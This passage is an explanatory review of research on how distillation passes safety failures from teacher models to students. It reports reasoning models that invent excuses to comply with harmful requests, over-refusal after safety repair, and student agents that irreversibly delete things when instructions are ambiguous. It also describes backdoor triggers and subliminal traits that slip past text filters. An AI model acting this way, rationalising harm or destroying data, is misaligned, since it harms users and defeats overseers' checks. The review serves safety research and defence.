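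### How reasoning can lead to compliance

The experiments with templates used models that answer directly. Reasoning models write out their working first, which gives them another way to fail. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes models whose reasoning identifies a request as harmful and then supplies an excuse to help with it. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that this was a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the user had not mentioned security testing, and gave a plan.

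The pair tested nine reasoning models on StrongREJECT. Attacks succeeded 60 to 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the models these nine were trained from. Excuses of this kind appeared in about 20 to 60 percent of the successful attacks. Some of the nine had learned to reason from a teacher's solutions and others through reinforcement learning alone, so the problem can arise without distillation.

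Some of these models classified harmful prompts correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was safe. They could still recognise harm but no longer reliably acted on it, so simple forgetting doesn't explain their behaviour well. They also don't seem to have copied their excuses from a teacher. The training examples for the s1.1 models are public, and the researchers didn't find common phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in them.

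To test whether the excuses caused the compliance or only accompanied it, Yong and Bach stopped s1.1-7B just after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. They compared the model's internal state after each version. The excuse made the model represent the request as less harmful and moved it towards complying, while the replacement sentence had almost no effect. Artificially strengthening the model's representation of harm after an excuse made it refuse more often.

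Zhao and colleagues found further evidence by making reasoning models skip their reasoning, inserting the end-of-reasoning marker at the start of their responses. This made all the models they evaluated safer. But it also removes the main benefit of a reasoning model, so it is mostly useful for requests that don't need reasoning.

These causes probably apply to different students. Excuses in the written reasoning can't explain the losses in models that answer directly, and a lack of refusals can't explain what happened to the students of o1-mini. But for reasoning models trained on mathematics and science, a lack of safety examples seems to be a large part of the problem, because adding a few largely fixes it.

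### Repair with safety examples

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its base model, adding 50 safety examples to the original 1,000. Each safety example contained reasoning about a harmful request based on AI companies' published usage policies. The new model refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and did as well as the original on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. In about 37 percent of its safe responses, the reasoning still included excuses for complying, but the model refused anyway.

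RealSafe-R1 trained the R1 students to be safer after distillation, using 15,000 examples of safety reasoning generated by R1 itself. A teacher that often complies with harmful requests can therefore still supply good safety examples if someone tells it when to refuse. The paper reports that the students kept their reasoning ability.

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom used about 50,000 examples to make R1 and all six of its students safer. Some were safety instructions on subjects such as discrimination, and others were worked reasoning problems, included to protect the models' existing skills. On CHiSafetyBench, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 10.7 points, refusals by 18.4 points and responses with constructive guidance by 14.7 points, while harmful responses fell by 1.5 points. The team found no significant decline in mathematics, science or programming. Because the new examples covered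 some of the same subjects as the benchmark, the improvement on other kinds of harmful request could be smaller.

After this kind of training, a model can do as well as before on math and science tests but start refusing harmless questions. Deniz and colleagues compared 121 models and found that those more resistant to jailbreaks also tended to refuse more harmless requests (the correlation between jailbreak resistance and answering harmless requests was −0.39). The tendency is moderate and has many exceptions, but it means that a repaired student also needs testing on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

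### Larger teachers and safer students

A developer repairing a student also has to choose which model writes the safety examples. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested whether the largest available model is the best choice. They used seven reasoning models as teachers, including R1 students with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and six instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights as students. Each teacher received a harmful or harmless prompt and the relevant safety policy, then wrote its reasoning and a response. The researchers filtered out unsafe responses and fine-tuned the students on the rest without showing them the policy. This method, called deliberative alignment, should teach a student to work out for itself which rules apply.

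The larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but they did not consistently produce safer students. Some large teachers worked badly with particular students, even when both had the same base model. Further reinforcement learning did not remove the differences.

A small teacher could still be a bad choice because it can make the model it teaches less useful. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost 48 to 57 percent of its score on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from the R1 student with 1.5 billion weights. It presumably copied the small model's weaker reasoning along with its safety reasoning.

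The students also remained inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight responses to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had initially produced an unsafe response produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe responses were closer to what the base model would have written, both in token probabilities and in the model's internal representations. In these cases the problem was the base model's old behaviour, which the safety training had suppressed but not completely replaced.

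The researchers used this to build a filter. The student writes eight responses, and the software picks the one whose internal representation is least like the base model's. This cut attack success rates by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6 percent in mathematics and 11.4 percent in general knowledge. The filter also requires generating eight responses and having a copy of the base model. A long passage of safety reasoning would differ from the base model's representation whether or not it ended in a safe answer, so the filter may partly be selecting for style.

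### A separate teacher for harmful prompts

A developer can distill safety and skill from two different teachers. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this to repair a model that someone has fine-tuned on a mixture of useful and harmful examples. The safety teacher is the original model from before the fine-tuning, and the skill teacher is the compromised model itself. The student learns to match the safety teacher's probabilities on harmful prompts and the skill teacher's on ordinary tasks. Despite the title, the published algorithm trains on stored examples rather than text the student generates, so it is closer to logit distillation.

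In the main experiment, the researchers taught three models to write database queries, using training data that also included 1,500 harmful examples. The table shows the results when the attack, the repair and the test all used each model's usual chat template.

| Model | Correct queries, compromised (%) | Correct queries, repaired (%) | Attack success rate, compromised (%) | Attack success rate, repaired (%) |
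|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.1 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 69.6 | 61.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 68.9 | 63.3 | 5.3 |

The repair barely reduced skill, and 1,500 training examples were enough to get this result for Llama. In a separate test, leaving out the skill teacher had little effect on safety but reduced the share of correct queries from 60.7 to 56.3 percent.

The repaired Llama model, like Budathoki's students, was weaker when the template changed. Its attack success rate rose from 2.4 to 19.7 percent when the researchers tested it on nearly plain text. Guo and colleagues treat this as a limit of all such repairs, but the original Llama model, which was the safety teacher, had similar rates of 1.7 percent in its chat template and 18.6 percent on plain text. The repaired model had copied its teacher closely, including this weakness.

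The same approach could work for an ordinary student that has lost its refusals, with the model it started from as the safety teacher and the student itself as the skill teacher. However, Guo's team tested the approach only on deliberately compromised models. It would also need a starting model that refuses reliably, and five of the six R1 students started from models that lacked the safety training given to the Instruct versions. For those five, a developer might use the Instruct version as the safety teacher instead.

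### Safety that survives further training

Even a successful repair may not last in an open-weight model, because the next developer can fine-tune it again. Shang and colleagues therefore measured safety both after distillation and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had included safety material in its pretraining data by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages in a safer form and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. The idea is that safety learned this early is harder to remove than safety added at the end.

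The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. It learned by on-policy distillation on prompts from the safety material, and also trained on ordinary instructions and standard safety examples to keep it useful. All the other models in the table had the same standard safety training.

| Model | Attack success rate before further fine-tuning (%) | After | Usefulness (%) |
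|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with instruction and safety training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| Student, standard safety training only | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Student, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Student, trained on SafeLM's own text | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Student, on-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary pretraining | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |

All the students looked safe at first, but after the mathematics training, the student that had learned on-policy from SafeLM was much more robust than the others. A developer who tested the students only on the day of release would have missed most of this difference.

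The student stayed useful even though its teacher, SafeLM, was weak. On a broad knowledge test with four options per question, the student scored 48.4 percent, while SafeLM scored 26.6 percent, about what guessing would give. Limiting the distillation to safety prompts apparently let the student copy the teacher's refusals without copying its ignorance. This result is better than Pathmanathan and Huang's with small teachers, whose students trained on complete written answers.

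The benefit was smaller for larger students from another family. After the mathematics training, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate was 11.9 percent with the method and 16.7 percent with standard safety training, and its usefulness was 54.5 and 52.1 percent. For Llama-3.2-3B, the attack success rates were 11.6 and 18.7 percent, and usefulness was about the same. The method also helped a Qwen model that handles images, whose attack success rate after further fine-tuning was 8.8 percent instead of 33.3.

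The evidence so far comes from one safety-pretrained teacher, and the method needs prompts from its pretraining material. The method also protects much better against careless fine-tuning than hostile fine-tuning. The researchers replaced some of the mathematics problems with harmful examples and tested the models on a different set of harmful questions. With no harmful examples, the distilled student's attack success rate was 21.4 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for the student with standard safety training. With 10 percent harmful examples, the rates were 51.0 and 57.4 percent, and from 20 percent upwards the two students differed little. The teacher, SafeLM, was still at 23.2 percent with 20 percent harmful examples, so the student had inherited only part of its resistance.

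## How a teacher's traits pass through unrelated data

SafeLM taught its student to refuse through text about harmful requests. A teacher can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. It matters for safety because developers usually check a teacher's output by reading or filtering it, and neither method can detect the trait in a list of numbers.

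### A preference taught with numbers

The procedure below comes from van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, who repeated the original experiment and extended it:

1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling it that it loves, say, owls. This model is the teacher.
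2. Show the teacher a short sequence of whole numbers between 0 and 999 and ask for up to 10 more. Collect 30,000 answers.
3. Discard any answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, then cut the rest to 10,000.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on those 10,000 answers. This copy is the student.
5. Fine-tune another copy in the same way on numbers from a model that never had the system prompt. This copy is the control.
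6. Ask both copies for their favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions 100 times each.

The researchers trained each student five times with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, which here were the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples.

The experiments covered actors and politicians as well as animals. One teacher had a system prompt about Donald Trump. Its student, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control.

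The numbers gave almost no sign of the preference. In data from a teacher that preferred pandas, some numbers appeared unusually often, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, but the same numbers were common in the control data. A simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart had an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random sequence from the panda teacher above a random one from the control, so guessing would score 0.5.

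Even a difference that small could be enough to train on, if it is real. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.53 means the two sets' average scores differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody could reliably tell which set a single sequence came from. But the student trains on a whole set, and with 10,000 sequences in each set, the difference between the averages would be about seven times the typical random error.

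### Differences between traits, tasks and models

Transfer was strongest in Qwen students and weaker in Google's Gemma. Ministral, an 8-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no transfer for any kind of trait. The researchers don't know why, though they suspect its earlier training, its prompt template or the way fine-tuning adjusts its weights. If someone finds the reason, developers might be able to make other models resistant too.

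Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students even became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals.

In another version, the teachers continued chess openings instead of number sequences. The students still picked up the teachers' preferences, but usually more weakly. The researchers checked only the notation of the moves, not whether they were legal, so poor data may explain some of the weakness. With number sequences, the effect grew stronger as the numbers got shorter, although the researchers had expected single-digit numbers to carry less information than three-digit ones.

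The training changed more than the students' favourites. The share of Qwen's answers to the animal questions that were valid fell from about 99 percent to about 50 percent. Qwen originally declined to name a favourite politician 20 to 25 percent of the time. It declined less often after learning from a teacher with a preference, although no training example contained a refusal or a political question.

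### A direction inside the model

A teacher's preference for an animal still transferred when researchers removed the numbers linked to that animal from the training data. This is evidence against an earlier explanation, that the preference transfers because particular numbers and animals are linked inside the model, so that making "087" more likely, for instance, also makes "owl" more likely.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a direction in the model's activations (its internal representations), like the refusal direction that Budathoki's team measured. Adding such a direction to the activations while a model runs is called steering, and it pushes the model towards the matching behaviour. The researchers measured one direction for the teacher and one for the student:

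$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here *h* stands for a model's activations, *s* for the system prompt, *x* for a request to continue a number sequence, and 𝔼 for the average over many such requests. The first line is the change the owl prompt makes to the original model, and the second is the change fine-tuning makes without the owl prompt.

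The owl prompt makes the model favour owls and also slightly changes the numbers it writes, in ways that depend on its particular weights. A copy of the same model can match those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which makes it favour owls too.

Several experiments support this account. The student's direction became steadily more like the teacher's during training, while a student trained on ordinary numbers showed little similarity. Steering the original model along the student's direction gave it the preference without fine-tuning. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference. Cancelling the direction in the teacher while it wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

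The account also predicts which traits will transfer. The team tested 16 animals, and Qwen's students mostly picked up preferences for the ones that steering could make Qwen prefer. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Steering did work for peacocks, and that preference transferred after ten passes through the data, though not after two.

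It also predicts that a student with different weights will learn little, because the traces in the numbers depend on the teacher's weights. To test this, the team checked whether steering a model towards a trait helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait. Steering reliably helped when the teacher was the same model, but it made OLMo, an open model, worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

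Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found further signs that the signal depends on details of the weights unrelated to meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of the teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

Blank and colleagues do not think a single direction explains everything. They saw transfer when they trained adapters, but none of the three models they tried showed it when they updated all the weights. Penligent's blog article *AI Model Distillation Safety* describes another 2026 paper with the same finding. Even if transfer is limited to adapters, it remains a risk because adapters are the most common type of derivative on Hugging Face.

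Transfer also depended on the method of updating the weights. In plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large updates drowned out the signal. The preference did transfer with Adam, a widely used alternative that scales the update for each weight separately. Other researchers report transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank's team could not reproduce that.

### How small differences build up

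Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how each training example contributes. For each of the teacher's responses *r* to a prompt *p*, they calculated a preference gap:

$$G = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{trait}}, p) - \log P(r \mid s_{\text{neutral}}, p)$$

They averaged the second term over several neutral system prompts. If a number sequence has a probability of 0.0012 with the owl prompt and 0.0010 without it, its gap is about 0.18. Some sequences have negative gaps, but the teacher more often writes the ones that the owl prompt makes more likely. The average gap is a KL divergence between the teacher's outputs with and without the prompt, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes what the teacher writes, even if it writes only numbers.

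For single examples, the gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step moved the student along the trait direction. The researchers then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and how far its student moved was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging would raise the correlation in any case, because it removes much of the randomness in single examples. But training a student also combines the effects of thousands of examples, so the higher figures are closer to what happens in practice.

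In Qwen, students trained on sequences with larger gaps clearly developed a stronger preference for owls. In Llama, only the group with the largest gaps showed a stronger preference.

### Why so much data is needed

Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples. A small dataset might contain too little information about the trait, or randomness might hide the information that is there. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a simplified experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They made the teacher by adding a known direction to a model's activations. The student was the original model with its weights frozen, and it could learn only a direction of its own, so the researchers could measure exactly how much of the teacher's direction it had recovered.

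Some students learned from the tokens the teacher had written (sequence distillation) and fell well short of recovering the direction, even with tens of thousands of examples. Others saw the same text but learned from the teacher's full probabilities (logit distillation), and they recovered the direction almost perfectly from a few hundred examples. The small dataset therefore contained enough information, and the randomness of the written tokens was the main obstacle.

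The reason has to do with how the trait shows up in the numbers. The teacher's direction has many components. Some change the numbers a lot and others hardly at all, although a weak component may matter a great deal for the trait. In the team's approximation, the share of a component that a student has recovered after *k* steps of training on full probabilities is:

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

Here λ measures how strongly the component affects the numbers, and η is the size of each training step. If ηλ is 0.1, the student recovers nearly all of the component within 100 steps. If ηλ is 0.001, it recovers only 10 percent after 100 steps and 63 percent after 1,000.

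The student therefore has to train for a long time to recover the weak components, and when it learns from written tokens, long training also amplifies random error. The variance of the final error in each component is about 1/(λ*N*), where *N* is the number of tokens in the training data. A component that affects the numbers 100 times less needs 100 times as many tokens for the same accuracy. Repeating the same data doesn't help, because the random choices in it stay the same. New answers to old prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts, which fits this explanation.

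This suggests that logit distillation could pass on a hidden trait with far less data than sequence distillation. But ordinary students adjust billions of weights instead of one direction, so they may need a very different amount of data.

### Teachers steered to refuse less

The same experiments can use harmful traits instead of a harmless preference for owls. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by steering them away from the refusal direction at five strengths. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained copies of the original model on the answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

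They tested teachers and students on 100 harmful prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table leaves out the weakest steering, which had little effect on either model.

| Steering strength | Llama teacher, attack success rate (%) | Llama student (%) | Qwen teacher (%) | Qwen student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
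| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Further training on ordinary tasks can weaken refusals by itself, as the experiments with prompt templates showed. The first row shows that it made almost no difference here, so nearly all of the students' drop in refusals came from the change to their teachers.

Qwen's students became steadily less safe as their teachers did, and at the highest strength they picked up 61 percent of the teacher's increase in attack success. Llama's students stayed safe until their teacher was complying with almost every request. Konig and colleagues think Llama's stronger safety training may resist the signal up to a point. At the highest strength, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs were incoherent, which makes the 33 percent in the last row less reliable.

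It is less certain that this transfer was subliminal. The prompts were harmless, but the answers were ordinary text, and a teacher steered away from refusing might leave out warnings or agree more readily even on innocent questions. A student could learn those habits from the wording of the answers. The researchers also didn't steer a teacher in a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of this size weakens a student's refusals. Either way, the result is worrying for developers, because a dataset made only from harmless questions produced a student that complied with most harmful ones.

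### An agent that learned to delete

Many models now work as agents, which act by calling software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent could pick up a dangerous habit from a teacher when the training data never showed that habit. They made the teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account posting spam. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs like reading files and producing reports.

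A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "remove", "clean" and "drop". The teacher's plans mentioned deletion so often that only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans passed the filter in three runs. The researchers trained fresh copies of the original model on those plans.

They then gave each student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, along with four destructive tools and ten neutral ones. The students wrote a plan for each task, and the researchers recorded whether the plan's first real action was destructive. Students of the deletion-prone teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

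In a second test, the students could actually use the tools for up to eight turns and look up information before acting. They irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model.

Part of the first result was unrelated to deletion. The researchers trained two sets of control students, whose teachers had also been fine-tuned but had not learned to delete. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched teacher, had trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, with a reversible action replacing each destructive one.

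| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only (%) | Destructive first choice, with tools (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of format-matched teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

All the fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans, usually with a single action. Their students learned to commit to an action at once, which sometimes happened to be destructive. When the students could investigate first, this effect mostly disappeared from the control groups' first choices. The deletion-prone teacher's students still chose a destructive action first 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched students. Dang and colleagues treat this gap as the effect of the trait itself.

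The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the three training runs behind the 35.5 percent average gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. All three were above the original model's rate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The effect also appeared in larger models. Qwen students with 14 billion weights chose destruction first 33.1 percent of the time, up from 3.8 percent, and students with 32 billion did so 22.8 percent of the time, up from 6.6 percent.

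The gap between the two models also depended on how many neutral tools were available. With only one, the original model chose destruction 77.2 percent of the time and the student 82.7 percent. The gap was widest with five, when the original chose destruction 9.2 percent of the time and the student 49.9 percent.

The team tried the same approach with shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Some students picked up their teacher's habit of using one particular command, but that test had only 20 tasks. On TerminalBench, a more realistic test of agents, the student set dangerously open file permissions first in 2 of 26 tasks, which the researchers say could be chance.

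### What might have carried the habit

After filtering, the deletion-prone teacher's plans still averaged about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model's, and always began with an instruction. But this style can't explain the students' destructive habit, because the control teachers wrote the same way and their students were far less destructive when they had tools to use.

The choice of actions doesn't explain it either, because the plans left after filtering contained milder actions than the format-matched teacher's plans. A student that simply copied those actions should have become more cautious.

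The filter itself may have passed on some information about the teacher's habit. It removed so many plans that only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original jobs were left in the three runs. Which jobs were left depended on where the teacher had tended to mention deletion, so the collection could reflect the habit even though every plan in it was clean. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also transferred in models with 14 and 32 billion weights, where the filter kept most of the plans.

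*Imprinting* (2026) rules out this kind of selection. Its teachers, including one that accepts harmful requests and one that avoids them, answer questions from a set of 16,364 in science, mathematics and related subjects. The researchers keep a question only if every teacher answered it correctly at least once, so all the students train on correct answers to the same questions.

Dang and colleagues suggest that a teacher's traits may pass to a student without any particular feature of the data carrying them. Training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviours that never appear in the text.

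### Students of other sizes and families

If that is right, a student that starts from different weights should inherit much less. Dang's team tested this with a smaller Llama model and with Qwen. These figures are for the plan-only test:

| Teacher | Student | Original model (%) | Student, average (%) | Three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 35.5 | 59.8, 8.8, 37.8 |
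| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 10.7 | 16.0, 2.2, 14.0 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 16.6 | 28.0, 21.8, 0.0 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 16.0 | 22.6, 5.2, 20.2 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2 | 25.5 | 35.4, 3.6, 37.4 |

The increases in the last three rows may not show that the habit passed between model sizes or families, because each is smaller than the 15.2 points by which the random-task control showed distillation alone could raise this score. The evidence for transfer between sizes is stronger in the test with tools, where the controls' first choices stayed close to the original model's. In that test, the Llama 8B teacher raised the smaller Llama's destructive first choices from 12.4 to 31.3 percent. For Qwen, the only result is from the plan-only test, in which one of the three students became less destructive than the original model.

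Other work also finds a weaker effect between different models. Liu and colleagues chose the examples with the largest gaps for the student that would train on them, but the transfer was still much weaker than within one model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a recent finding by Draganov and colleagues that traits can cross between models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Developers' training sets are usually similarly broad, unlike lists of numbers.

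A shared base model is also common in practice. So many new language models derive from Qwen that a developer could easily pick a teacher and a student with the same starting weights, perhaps without knowing it.

### A Chinese teacher and an American student

Some American officials worry that models distilled from Chinese ones will inherit Chinese censorship. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested this at CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

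To measure censorship, they compared answers to matched questions. In *Show HN*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, gives the example of pairing a question about China's Great Leap Forward with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored how fully a model answered each question, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human scores. On the 76 core political pairs, DeepSeek's answers were 45.45 points more evasive about China than about the matched subject.

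The student didn't pick this up. Penligent quotes figures from CTGT that put the gap at 0.43 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and −1.39 for the version that learned from DeepSeek. The founder says every student is within 1 point of its base, which doesn't quite match these figures, but in both accounts the student is far from its teacher.

The result fits the evidence that subliminal learning is weak between unrelated models, but the experiment was unlikely to detect any such learning. DeepSeek wrote only a short hint at the point where the student's reasoning first went wrong, and the student continued from there and trained on about 100 tokens of its own text. Penligent counts only a few hundred training examples, compared with 10,000 in the number experiments. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that learned from its own hints did just as well at finance, so the student may have learned very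 little from DeepSeek.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not look at general safety behaviour. The company plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* on the Swedish news site Realtid, describes research with the opposite result, in which a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit some of its silence on sensitive subjects. If those answers touched on the sensitive subjects, ordinary copying would explain the difference, because CTGT's training data contained nothing about them.

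### Why filtering the text is not enough

Dang's team tried to improve its filter by adding a second model that checked each remaining plan for any hint of destruction. In a small test, this model caught all five destructive plans that contained none of the banned words and passed all three harmless ones. On the real data, it removed one plan. The students trained on the remaining plans chose destruction first 41.8 percent of the time, slightly more than before, though the difference is well within the variation between runs.

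Rewriting the data may not help either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits survived accurate paraphrasing and even transferred through text whose content contradicted them. A filter still removes openly harmful examples, but it works only on a text's meaning, and a student can learn from details that don't affect that meaning.

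Other defences change the training. Liu and colleagues measured how far the student moved along the trait direction and added a penalty to the loss whenever that movement left a set range. In one experiment, this reduced malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent while only slightly reducing performance on the student's main task. But the developer has to know which trait to measure, and a developer who already suspected a trait could simply test for it.

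*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding traits that nobody has thought to look for. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes the same base model on each. The tasks change the weights differently, so whatever the changes have in common may come from a trait of the teacher. Some of these traits could presumably be harmless, such as its writing style. Hadley and Gultepe suggest checking the data before training finishes, because the weight updates the data produces are correlated with the direction used to steer the teacher.

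Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both the teacher and the student behave in ambiguous situations. Their student models scored close to the original model on general knowledge and mathematics. When a task explicitly forbade deletion, almost every group of students made destructive choices in only 0 to 3 percent of trials. A developer who ran only those tests would have approved a model that destroyed something in about a third of its episodes when the instructions left the choice open.

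## Triggers and suppressed abilities: behaviour the teacher does not show

Tests in ambiguous situations can reveal a habit such as deleting files, but they will usually miss behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or number. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the word or number its trigger. Tests can also miss an ability that the developer has trained the teacher not to use. Neither shows up in the teacher's ordinary answers, but a student may still acquire them, depending on what it learns from, how much data it gets and which weights it starts with.

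### A refusal trigger and four ways to distil

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained two teachers, a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 4 model, to refuse any request that contained a trigger and to answer other requests normally. The teachers refused 98.5 to 100 percent of requests with the trigger.

The students learned from 3,000 examples, which were either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions. For each kind of example, one student trained on the teacher's text alone and another on the teacher's 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at each position. None of the examples taught the students to refuse when they saw the trigger. Some students were fresh copies of the teacher's original model, and others were smaller models from the same family.

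The researchers designed a trigger to survive distillation, and the table shows how many triggered requests the students refused, according to an AI judge. The teachers were the 1.7B Qwen model and the 4B Gemma model.

| Student | Before distillation (%) | Numbers, text (%) | Numbers, probabilities (%) | Ordinary answers, text (%) | Ordinary answers, probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
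| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

When requests contained the trigger, students that trained on text refused at most 3 percent of them, while those that matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary answers refused 19 to 85.5 percent. The Gemma-4B student refused only about 4 percent of requests without the trigger, so it had not simply become more cautious overall.

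The team also tried a made-up word and two arbitrary numbers as triggers. With these triggers, students trained on probabilities from ordinary answers refused 6.5 to 46 percent of the time. Students trained on text refused at most 5.5 percent of the time, and the original models had already refused up to 6 percent of the same requests. Most of these results come from a single training run.

A teacher's probabilities can reveal more than its text. Suppose the backdoor training raises the probability that an ordinary answer begins with "Sorry" from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent. A set of 3,000 written answers would contain about three such openings, too few to teach a student much. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities would receive the raised value with every answer.

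De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, showed that backdoors designed to survive distillation can work in students up to about 60 percent of the time. They also tested six ordinary backdoors, which made a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, the teachers complied 10 to 93 percent of the time, but the students complied less than 6 percent, even though they had matched the teachers' probabilities.

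This is much less transfer than Mansurov's team found with its arbitrary triggers. The models and training examples differed, but the behaviour itself may also matter. A student with safety training already refuses some requests, so learning to refuse more often may be quite easy, whereas to comply with harmful requests it has to overcome that training.

Training on enough of a teacher's text can also pass on a trigger. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers gave a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name. Three copies of the original model learned the backdoor by matching this teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences. Another copy trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote, and it first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. During training on 4.5 million examples, it reached a rate of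 17.0 percent French answers on prompts with the female names used to train the backdoor, and it never answered in French when the name was male or absent.

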